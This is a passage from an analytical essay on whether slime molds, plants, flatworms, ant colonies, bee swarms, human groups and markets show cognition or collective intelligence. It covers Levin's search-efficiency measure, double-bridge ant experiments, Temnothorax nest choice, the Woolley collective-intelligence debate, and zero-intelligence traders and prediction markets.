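People who study cognition in brainless organisms also disagree about how simple an organism can be and still have it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that being alive is enough. In *Slime mould*, Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017) apply Lyon's approach to the slime mold *Physarum* but deny that staying alive is sufficient. They require a regulatory system that is partly independent of the organism's metabolism, responds to outside conditions and changes how the metabolism runs. One of their examples is how the slime mold turns into a dry crust when food runs out.

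Rosciglione proposes a stricter test for plants. An organism has cognition if it combines several signals depending on context, selects among responses, uses information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjusts as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response description can't capture. A shoot that bends toward light because auxin builds up on its shaded side would not pass on that evidence alone.

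### Problem spaces and the cognitive light cone

Levin and his collaborators prefer to define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. They describe this as competence in moving through a problem space, the set of states a system could be in. The states are locations for a rat in a maze, and might be patterns of gene activity or body shapes for a group of cells. The cells' goal is a region of that space that they return to after a disturbance.

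Kidney tubules in newts are one of the better examples of cells reaching the same end by different means. A cross-section normally has eight to ten cells around a hollow center. When biologists made newts with extra copies of their genome, the cells were larger and fewer of them formed the same structure. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself and left a hollow in the middle. Perry found this flexibility missing in the thermostat, which has a single switch. But the cells may simply follow one rule in both cases, bending until they meet something.

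Levin compares systems with very different goals by their "cognitive light cone", the largest goal, in space and time, that a system can pursue. The term comes from physics, where a light cone is the region of space and time that an event can affect or be affected by. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar concentration around it. A person's can extend to stabilizing world food prices over the coming century, beyond the person's own life. Single cells work on a scale of microns and minutes, while a salamander's cells together rebuild a whole limb. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* warns that a single cone is a simplification, since a honeybee can navigate over a wide area while planning only a short way ahead.

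The light cone is useful for describing what changes when cells form a body. It is limited as a measure of intelligence because the size of a goal is a poor guide to the skill needed to reach it. For example, a thermostat that heats a cathedral maintains a much larger region than a bacterium does. Someone also has to decide first what the goal is, as with the thermostat.

### Measuring intelligence against a random search

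Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure skill directly, by comparing an organism with something that moves at random through the same problem space:

$$K = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right)$$

- $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves. The cost may be energy or, as in their examples, time.
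- $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average cost for the organism.
- $K$ is the search efficiency. It is 0 for a system that does no better than chance, and each additional unit means that the organism is ten times as efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 microns away, about ten times its own length. An amoeba wandering at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square microns per minute. Dividing the squared distance by this rate gives a random search time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times as efficient as random wandering, and $K$ is about 2.2 to 2.3.

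The result depends on rough inputs. Another common formula for random movement halves the blind search time, which lowers $K$ to between 1.9 and 2. The 100-second travel time also looks too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin say the amoeba pushes out a 3-micron projection about every 15 seconds. Even if each projection moved the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take 500 seconds, and $K$ would be about 1.5 or 1.6.

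Their other example depends much more on its assumptions. Within three days, barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms placed in it, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts are either more active or less active in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten of these, and calculate that its cells would take about $10^{20}$ years to try every combination. That gives a $K$ of about 21, which they consider a conservative estimate. If the worm needed only the right five, the same calculation would give a $K$ of less than 9. The calculation also assumes that a wrong combination gives no hint of the right one. If cells could tell when a partial change had helped, even a very simple procedure would be enormously faster than blind search.

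Beating chance isn't enough for intelligence. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl much faster than it would get there by random steps. Chis-Ciure and Levin could exclude the marble because their definition of a problem space includes a way of evaluating states by the system's own goals or needs, and a marble has none. But $K$, their measure of how much a system outperforms random search, plays no part in excluding it. They accept that $K$ is not the same as cognition in the full sense. Its main benefit may be that researchers who use it must state what they are comparing an organism with.

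### Maps in place of a definition

*Cognition spaces* (2026), by Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, suggests that researchers stop looking for a definition and compare systems on a map instead. Biologists have done something similar with life, which they also find hard to define. The paper presents three maps, one for systems without neurons, one for systems with neurons and artificial agents, and one for combinations of people and AI.

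The first map has three axes, which measure the complexity of a system's spatial arrangement, computation and development. It includes bacteria, slime molds, the immune system and small living robots built from animal cells, with a simple worm that has neurons for comparison. The positions are relative, so the distances between systems have no exact meaning. Most of the map is empty, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of evolution, physical limits and the kinds of system that engineers have tried to build so far.

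Some biologists and philosophers attribute a slime mold's behavior in a maze partly to the experimenter's walls, which limit what it can do, and partly to its own growth. They therefore give the cell less credit than the term "maze-solving" implies.

The maps still depend on definitions. Solé and colleagues describe cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they need some such description to decide what to include. Someone who thinks cognition requires concepts would choose different axes and might place nothing on the first map.

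### Adams's objection

In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that bacteria and plants process information and adjust their behavior, but that none of this is cognition. In his view, cognition requires internal states with content, meaning states that are about something and can be true or false. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he requires these states to represent things, to represent them under one description rather than another, and to be able to misrepresent them.

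Sims reports Adams's example of the second feature. A room's warming and the rise in the average kinetic energy of its air molecules are the same event, so a person who feels the warmth senses both. But someone can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. The thought represents the event in a particular way, and Adams holds that the internal states of bacteria and plants never do this, however flexible their chemistry.

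Sims agrees that cognition requires states that are about something but thinks Adams asks for too much by also requiring concepts. Many cognitive scientists study abilities that don't seem to need concepts. For example, a baseball player can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball stays steady in view, without working out where it will land. Sims proposes a continuum with human thought at one end and yeast near the other. When glucose, its preferred food, begins to run low, some wild yeast starts making the proteins it needs to digest another sugar, galactose. The yeast is using energy to prepare for a shortage that hasn't arrived, and Sims takes this to show that its internal state is directed at the future. If someone then added more glucose, the preparation would be wasted, which is at least something like a mistake.

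In Levin's preferred example, researchers briefly exposed flatworms to a chemical that changed the pattern of voltages across their tissues. The worms still had one head and looked normal, but pieces cut from them grew into worms with two heads, and kept doing so when researchers cut them again. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a representation of the body to be built after an injury. It doesn't show how many heads the worm currently has, because it changed while the worm still had one.

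This is an impressive discovery about how bodies store information, but it doesn't answer Adams. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C also stores a state that doesn't yet exist and acts to bring it about. Anyone who says the worm's pattern has content in Adams's sense needs to explain why the position of the thermostat's dial doesn't, or accept that it does.

### Facts, research strategy and words

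Part of the disagreement is only about words. In articles published in September 2026, Rosciglione and Trewavas both hold that plants combine many signals and adjust their growth to suit conditions. Trewavas calls this intelligence, while Rosciglione calls it distributed adaptive regulation. Rosciglione denies that plants are intelligent in the sense of consciously deliberating, but Trewavas doesn't claim that they are. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* gives a definition that requires behavior to be "intentional" as well as flexible. A botanist could accept plant intelligence on one definition and reject it on the other without changing any belief about plants.

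Other disagreements are factual, such as whether single cells can learn by association. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a skeptical 2021 review by Loy and colleagues. A result that several laboratories could repeat would persuade such critics. It would probably not persuade Adams, since an organism might connect two stimuli without having a concept of either. An experiment more relevant to Adams's objection would train an organism to avoid a food it detects by one cue, then present the same food so that the organism could detect it only by a different cue. If the organism still avoided the food, without having learned to link the two cues, its internal state would seem to be about the food and not just the stimulus. This is close to the test Dretske proposed.

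Levin and his collaborators mainly defend a research strategy. Hartl and colleagues treat a cognitive description of a system as a hypothesis about which methods will work on it: rewiring it, resetting its goals, training it with rewards or giving it reasons. The two-headed worms support this strategy, because researchers changed the body plan by resetting a stored pattern without editing any genes. A skeptic can reply that researchers got this result by studying voltages in tissue and didn't need to mention cognition. The strategy would be weakened if methods borrowed from psychology regularly predicted and controlled cells no better than ordinary biochemistry does.

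The philosopher Carrie Figdor raises a different problem, which Chis-Ciure and Levin also discuss. Figdor thinks biologists should identify a cognitive function partly by its evolutionary history and the structures that carry it out, so similar performance in a plant and an animal isn't enough to show that they share a function. The evidence would have to come from comparing lineages. If the ion channels that plants and animals inherited from a common ancestor turned out to do unrelated jobs in the two groups, the argument from ancient mechanisms would be much weaker.

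Success in the laboratory would not answer Adams's objection, though. He objects to biologists using cognitive words for plants and bacteria only if they mean them literally, so he can accept every discovery the words inspire. Levin and his collaborators think such words can be judged only by their usefulness.

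## Experiments comparing ant colonies, bee swarms and human groups with their members

Researchers can give the same problem to an ant colony and to a single ant taken from it, which they can't do with a plant and one of its leaves. This lets them test for collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems that its members' individual abilities don't explain.

A group might solve a problem that none of its members can solve. It might also do better than its best member, or only better than its average member. Beating the average member is the easiest, because arithmetic alone can do it. Suppose three people guess that a jar holds 80, 100 and 150 beans, and it actually holds 120. The closest guess is off by 20, but the average of the guesses is 110, which is off by only 10. In general, if $n$ people make guesses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with an average of $\bar{x}$, and the true number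 is $t$, then:

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average guess. The first term on the right is the average of the individual squared errors, and the second measures how much the guesses differ from one another. The second term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average individual squared error. The best individual guess can still beat the average, as the guess of 100 would have if the jar had held 100 beans.

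A fair test also needs a task that suits both individuals and groups. No puzzle suits both a neuron and a brain, but *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* points out that ants carry small loads alone and large ones in teams, so experimenters could build the same puzzle in several sizes.

### Ants on a double bridge

In 1989 Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and their colleagues gave colonies of Argentine ants a bridge to food that split into two branches. These ants leave a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, wherever they walk. Deneubourg's formula for the probability that an ant takes the left branch, in the form given by Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, is:

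$$P_L = \frac{(h+L)^a}{(h+L)^a+(h+R)^a}$$

- $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of pheromone on the left and right branches.
- $h$ sets how much pheromone it takes to have a noticeable effect.
- $a$ sets how strongly the ants favor the branch with more pheromone.

Goss and colleagues used $h = 20$ and $a = 2$. Suppose that the branches are equally long, each ant adds one unit of pheromone to the branch it takes, and none evaporates. By chance, six of the first ten ants go left. The next ant then goes left with probability $26^2/(26^2+24^2)$, or 54%. If traffic from then on divides exactly as the formula predicts on average, the small lead keeps growing:

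| Ants so far | Pheromone, left | Pheromone, right | Chance that the next ant goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 54% |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 61% |
| 500 | 351 | 149 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 794 | 206 | 93% |

With $a = 1$, the chance of going left would stay at 52%, and neither branch would win.

The formula is the same for both branches, so the preference for a short branch must come from timing. In the model, an ant crosses the short branch in 20 seconds and takes proportionally longer on the long one. Ants on the short branch therefore reach the far end sooner and leave pheromone at the fork there, where ants returning from the food choose a branch. For a while, only the short branch has pheromone at both ends.

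*Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (Manoj and Prasath, 2026) summarizes the results. When the branches were equally long, each colony settled on one at random. Colonies chose the shorter branch in 15 of 18 trials when the other was 1.4 times as long, and in all 14 trials when it was twice as long. But when the experimenters added the short branch half an hour after the start, only 2 of 18 colonies switched to it. The slime mold model had a similar weakness when tubes responded too strongly to flow.

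The colony's formula describes a single ant poorly. Perna and colleagues filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena and estimated how much pheromone lay on either side of each ant from where others had walked. The ants turned toward the stronger side by an angle proportional to $(L-R)/(L+R)$, up to about 35 degrees. This is a proportional response, like $a = 1$, which should leave the traffic divided. But when the researchers simulated ants with this rule on a bridge, about 70% ended up on one branch. The simulated ants wobble as they walk, which turns a slight bias in direction into a larger bias in which branch they reach. As a result, the traffic responds more steeply to pheromone than any single ant does.

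Manoj and Prasath derive similar behavior from a different assumption, that each ant moves so as to reach food and nest as efficiently as possible, with later rewards counting for less. They find that this discounting has the same role in their equations as pheromone evaporation. Traffic then divides between branches as electric current does, except that a trail's resistance falls as ants mark it. If the ants gain too much from being near others, however, they gather partway along the trail and fewer reach the food.

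The bridge experiments don't show that a colony does better than an ant would, because they include no lone ants.

### How a swarm of bees chooses a nest

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues worked out how the swarm settles on one:

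1. A scout inspects a hole, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site and its duration gives the distance. The better the site, the more times the scout repeats the dance.
2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site themselves and may dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every return trip and eventually stops, so support for a mediocre site dies out unless new scouts keep joining.
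3. Scouts from one site butt their heads against bees dancing for another and emit a short beep. This is the stop signal, and it makes the dancer more likely to quit.
4. Scouts at a site respond to how many others are there. Once there is a quorum, roughly 20 or 30 at the same time, they return and rouse the swarm to fly, even if some bees are still dancing for other sites.

In one experiment, on an island without suitable trees, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms one roomy box and four boxes too small to be very attractive. Four out of five swarms chose the roomy one.

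The way a bee swarm chooses a nest site resembles a standard model of how brains decide. In that model, two populations of neurons gather evidence for two options. Each population excites itself and suppresses the other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. In a swarm, dances correspond to the excitation, stop signals to the suppression and the quorum to the threshold. The suppression matters most when two sites are equally good, because without it the swarm could remain divided. The resemblance makes it easier to think of a swarm as deciding something, but it doesn't show that a swarm decides better than a single bee. To test whether a group decides better than its members, researchers turned to an ant that will choose a nest on its own.

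### Colonies and lone ants choosing a home

The ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* lives in small colonies in rock crevices. When a colony needs a new nest, a scout that likes a site leads a single nestmate there, and the nestmate may then lead another. Better sites gain supporters faster. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying their nestmates there, which is much quicker than leading them. An isolated worker, given some of the colony's young to move, will also pick a site and carry them to it.

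In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) gave lone ants and whole colonies a choice of either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Colonies did equally well with two or eight, according to ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*. Lone ants did much worse with eight, and Science News reports that they chose a good nest only half the time, no better than chance. Colonies handle eight nests better because each ant visits only one or two and leaves the rest to others, while a lone ant visits many.

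That is a clear win for the colony, at least over the average ant, but a second experiment showed that colonies do not always do better. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and two colleagues (2013) offered colonies and lone ants a choice between a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and one whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies chose correctly more often than lone ants when the nests were almost equally dark, but less often when one was much brighter. Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that in the easiest tests, lone ants chose the dark nest 90% of the time and colonies only 80%.

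The same positive feedback explains both results. It amplifies a slight advantage that a single ant would probably miss. But if several ants happen to find the worse, bright nest early, they can recruit a quorum before any ant has found the dark one. A lone ant usually visits both nests and will almost certainly see the difference.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, looked at how long colonies and individual ants took to choose a nest. In one model of animal decisions, the animal compares its options directly, so choosing between two takes longer than accepting one. In another, the animal evaluates each option independently and takes the first to become acceptable, so having two options shortens the average time. For example, if a single nest takes either 100 or 200 minutes to be accepted, with equal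 probability, the average is 150 minutes. With two such nests, there is a three in four chance that at least one is accepted in 100 minutes, so the average falls to 125.

Lone ants took longer when they had a good and a poor nest to choose from than when they had only one nest. Colonies were faster with two nests than with one, as the race model predicts. Lone ants picked the poor nest 16% of the time and colonies 18%, so neither was much more accurate. The paper also reports from earlier work that decoys sway lone ants, as they do slime molds, but sway colonies much less.

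Testing individuals in isolation may exaggerate some of these differences. Worker ants rarely have to choose a home alone and have not evolved to do so, as Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik acknowledge. A lone ant's failure in the laboratory may therefore be due to the unusual situation rather than a lack of ability.

### Ants and people with the same awkward load

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) tested ants and people on a version of the piano movers' problem, in which they had to get a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways. The obvious first move, pushing the long end through, does not lead to a solution. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 2.5 millimeters long, which mistook the load for food and wanted to bring it home. The researchers scaled the load and the rooms to the number of solvers. Ants worked alone,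 in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, while people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26.

Some of the human groups could talk freely. The others wore masks and dark glasses and could not speak or gesture, so, like the ants, they had little information except how the load moved. Force sensors in the handles recorded who pulled and when.

Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* gives approximate success rates for the puzzle. Very few lone ants solved it. Small groups of ants solved it about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough time. About 60% of people working alone succeeded in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17% of silent groups and 75% of groups that could talk. People generally did better than ants, though the best ant groups did better than the worst human groups.

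The groups that talked did only slightly better than individuals, and they spent a lot of time discussing. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, written by the laboratory that ran the experiment, describes these groups' performance as similar to that of their average member and worse than that of their best. So the large ant groups met the most demanding standard, or nearly met it, by solving a puzzle that almost no single ant could solve, while people gained little from working in groups.

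The large ant groups were persistent. In a model that closely matched their behavior, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. A few newcomers can't turn a load carried by 80 ants, so it slides along a wall until it meets an opening, much as a person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. With seven ants, the load jerks about and keeps returning to the same dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory of the group, which individual ants lack.

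An earlier experiment on the same species shows that the group does more than average its members' opinions. When the load meets an obstacle, it begins to swing from side to side, which carries it around the edge. If every ant pulled toward the nest, the load would stay pressed against the obstacle. No ant has to notice the obstacle for the swing to start. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) attributes the swing to conflict between ants that pull toward the nest and ants that follow the load.

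A skeptic could compare this memory to the momentum of a heavy ball, which keeps going the way it was pushed. To test this, one could build a motorized T that holds its course, slides along walls and occasionally changes direction at random. If it got through the doorways as often as 80 ants do, persistence would be enough to explain their success. The ants would still produce that persistence themselves, through rules that also help them outside the laboratory, but the puzzle would be weaker evidence of anything like thought.

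The silent human groups did badly because people tended to pull in the direction they expected others to choose. This was usually the obvious direction, which was wrong, and then everyone joined in. People who would have stopped to think when alone went along with the group, giving up a better plan that an ant would not have had.

### Do human groups have a general ability?

Testing whether a group is good at problems in general takes more than one puzzle. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern in a single score, the general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in 192 small groups by giving them a variety of tasks, such as brainstorming and joint puzzles. A single score for each group accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance, and it also predicted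 how well the group did on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlations as 0.52 for a game of checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design problem. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for 27% of the variation between groups in checkers but only 8% in design. The average intelligence of the members did not predict performance on either task very well.

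Woolley and colleagues found that groups scored higher when their members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. If they were right, a manager could build a clever team without hiring especially clever people.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson reanalyzed six samples and concluded that the factor explained little of the groups' performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Groups that don't try do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks correlate even if no general ability exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

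Two larger analyses reached different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, about twice as important as their individual skill according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) estimated the correlation between the factor and performance on separate tasks at 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.40. It also found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed.

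That pattern is a good reason for caution, since Woolley also co-wrote the analysis by Riedl and colleagues. It may have an innocent explanation, such as the number of tasks. Most of the independent samples used only three to five, while Woolley's group often used eight or more, and a general factor is harder to find with a short test. But a later paper, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between a group's score and turn-taking, emotion reading or the proportion of women. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favor a more complicated model with separate factors for a group's memory, attention and reasoning beneath the general one.

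Even a well-established factor wouldn't show that groups outperform their members, because it comes from comparing groups with other groups. Some teams could be reliably better than others at every task even if each team would have done better by giving the work to its most capable member. *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* compared people with their groups and found that groups beat their average member significantly only on hard problems, hardly differed from their best member, and took longer. *Temnothorax* colonies also had their advantage on hard choices.

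### An intelligent group or a good way of combining information

The three people who guessed the number of beans did not need to meet, because someone else could average their guesses. It would be odd to call the three of them an intelligent group. Ants in a colony combine what they have found themselves, by recruiting one another. Traders also combine their own information, by trading with one another, but when AI programs answer separately and a person counts their votes, the person does the combining.

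Colonies and brains both combine information, so anyone who argues that a colony isn't intelligent because it merely does that needs to identify something that brains do with information and colonies don't. In a simulation described in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, each scout can only accept or reject a site by its own fixed standard. Because the standards vary, a large enough group can still tell apart sites of nearly equal quality. One could say much the same of neurons that fire at different thresholds.

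The parallel with brains also has limits. Colonies decide faster with two nests than with one, as the race model predicts, but that model also fits objects that make no decisions. The first of two kettles to boil will, on average, boil sooner than a single kettle. Some colony-level abilities are also very simple. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that ants abandon a nest together when the ground gets too warm, and that larger colonies tolerate higher temperatures before they leave. This threshold is a property of the colony, but responding to it takes not much more than a thermostat with an adjustable dial.

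A better argument for the colony's intelligence is the range of tasks it can do. Ants find food, choose homes and move awkward loads together, which counts in the colony's favor under Legg and Hutter's definition. The argument is weaker under Wang's definition, which requires learning from experience. Dreyer and colleagues assume that crazy ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the obstacle. The Argentine ants' trail recorded where they had walked, but it kept 16 of 18 colonies on the long branch after a shorter one had opened.

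An experimenter could test directly whether a colony learns by giving it the same T-shaped load every day. If the colony got faster, individual ants might have learned the way. The experimenter could then wait until all the original carriers had died and been replaced. If the colony was still faster than an untrained one, it would have kept something that no longer depended on any ant that had done the task.

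## Markets: laboratory auctions, simulated traders and limits on computation

Like the ants in a colony, the traders in a market each know only part of what matters. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) saw the main problem an economy has to solve as how to use such scattered knowledge. If one person knew what everybody wanted and what resources were available, finding the best use for those resources would be a matter of calculation. But much of the knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, and only a few people have any one piece of it.

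Hayek uses tin to show how prices help people coordinate. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. A can maker doesn't need to know which happened, because the higher price is reason enough to use less tin or switch to another material. Switching raises demand for that material, and the effects spread through the economy. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin although only a handful know why. Hayek compares them to engineers who watch a few dials, and he thinks people stumbled on this system without designing or understanding it.

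The argument makes it plausible that prices move in the right direction, but not that they reach the right level. Hayek thought the adjustments were probably never perfect. Economists later measured how close prices come to the right level.

### A market in a classroom

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asks for everyone to hear, and anyone may accept an offer at any time. A buyer and seller who made a deal dropped out until the next round, when everyone started again with the same card.

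Smith could use the cards to calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. In his first test, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, that price was $2.00. Trades averaged $1.80 in the first round, then $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 in the next four. The economist Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that thousands of later experiments have firmly established that prices move close to equilibrium in such markets.

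The form of the auction seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, Edward Chamberlin let traders walk around and bargain in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the traders missed many of the possible gains. Smith made all offers public and repeated the rounds so that traders could learn. He wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some such learning.

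### Traders that bid at random

Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode found that most of the gains from trade don't depend on learning. Sunder had asked students in a course on program trading to trade by hand and then write programs to trade for them. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one in a single line of code. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the good is worth to them. A seller asks a random amount between the good's cost and 200 dollars. The program has no memory and isn't designed to make a large profit, but it never offers to trade at a loss.

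Twelve copies of this "zero-intelligence" trader captured about 99% of the possible gains, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found several bugs, but none that changed the result, which they published in 1993.

A market of three buyers and three sellers shows how this can happen:

| Buyer | Most the buyer will pay (dollars) | Seller | Least the seller will accept (dollars) |
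|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | Dee | 2 |
| Bob | 8 | Eli | 4 |
| Cal | 3 | Fay | 9 |

The gain from a trade is the buyer's limit minus the seller's limit. The price only divides this gain between them. The largest possible total gain is 12 dollars, reached when Ann and Bob buy from Dee and Eli. At any price between 4 and 8 dollars, only these four want to trade, so any price in that range is an equilibrium. If all six traded regardless of losses, the total gain would be 6 dollars.

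Now suppose that a randomly chosen buyer and seller meet and each names a random price within their limits, with asks going no higher than 10 dollars. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. For a buyer with limit $v$ and a seller with limit $c$, where $v$ is larger than $c$, the chance of a deal at any one meeting is:

$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(10-c)}$$

This is 40% for Ann and Dee, 5% for Ann and Fay, and 2% for Cal and Dee. Cal and Eli can never agree. If people leave after trading, and the meetings continue until no one remaining can trade without a loss, the best outcome occurs 87% of the time. The average total gain is $11.31, or 94% of the maximum.

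The best pairing in this market usually comes about without anyone looking for it, because people who value the good highly tend to bid more and people who can supply it cheaply tend to ask for less. An auction's rules can strengthen this tendency. Sunder calculates that, in the worst case, random traders average 50% efficiency if they get only one round of bids and asks, and that further rounds raise this minimum to 81%. Two other important rules are that traders must honor their offers and that the highest bids and lowest asks go first.

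### What the random traders can't explain

Random traders are much worse at finding a price than at capturing gains. Ann and Dee may agree on any price from 2 to 10 dollars. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices in typical trading periods had a standard deviation of 8.53 in zero-intelligence markets and 1.70 in human ones. Random prices tend to converge during a trading day as the keenest traders drop out, but the next day they are as scattered as before, whereas people remember yesterday's prices. When Gjerstad gave simulated traders a simple way of learning which offers others would accept, the standard deviation fell to 1.74.

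*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price can also be wrong when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers and every seller's limit is 5 dollars. Competition should push the price down to 5, but random sellers never ask for less than that and nearly always ask for more, so the average stays above it. The price also stayed too high among Smith's human traders. When every seller's limit was 3.10 dollars, the average price fell only from 3.53 to 3.32 over four rounds. Cliff and Bruten gave the random traders a simple form of learning, which brought their prices significantly closer to those of people. *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets* (Othman, 2008) found an error in Cliff and Bruten's formula for the distribution of random prices, but accepted that average prices can be far from equilibrium.

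Researchers also disagree about whether the rule against losses belongs to the market or to the traders. Gode and Sunder treated it as discipline that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that an exchange can check whether a buyer has enough money but not how much the buyer values the good, so enforcing the rule would take interrogations and searches. They conclude that avoiding losses is a small but crucial piece of rationality in the traders, since random traders without it do not reach efficient outcomes. This seems right, and Sunder now says that traders need the judgment to avoid losses. But *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that this judgment no longer secures efficiency when traders can't keep drawing new random prices, and that the rules of the market then matter.

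Sunder concludes that some intelligence seems to be embedded in the rules and structure of markets. One could equally credit the people who developed those rules, as one might credit a thermostat's engineer. By Pei Wang's definition, the market of random traders is not intelligent, because it doesn't learn from experience. A market of human traders does improve, but the traders may be doing all the learning.

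### Forecasts from prediction markets

Prediction markets test whether prices can combine what traders know about the world as well as reflect what they want. A typical contract pays one dollar if a certain candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance that the candidate will win.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studies betting on the 2024 US elections, using data supplied by the exchange Kalshi. It grades daily forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For the presidential race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three leading models based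 on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the presidential race had only one outcome. The markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the models did, so once he won, the markets would have scored better even if they had been overconfident. Kalshi's better performance than the models in 19 Senate races is more informative. It did worse than the models in 24 House races, where people had traded less than 250,000 dollars in total.

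Kalshi's traders did not resemble the electorate, as 86% were men and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. The price therefore depended mostly on a minority who traded heavily and, Crane and Strumpf argue, for profit, whereas an average of guesses about a jar of beans counts everyone equally.

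Othman had argued that prediction markets don't need such experts, because simulated traders who bid at random around their own beliefs produce prices much like those in real markets. However, the simulation assumes that the traders' beliefs average out to the true probability. It shows that a market can combine knowledge its traders already have, even if none of them trades cleverly.

Market forecasts also have persistent errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Le estimates that a Kalshi contract priced at 75 cents pays off about 89% of the time if it concerns politics and about 69% if it concerns the weather. Le also cites two 2025 analyses, by Bürgi and colleagues and by Reichenbach and Walther, that found such markets informative but biased. In principle, traders could profit from the political error by buying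 underpriced favorites, which would raise their prices. The error has persisted on both exchanges, so too few traders seem to do this, perhaps because it would tie up their money for months.

### Bubbles

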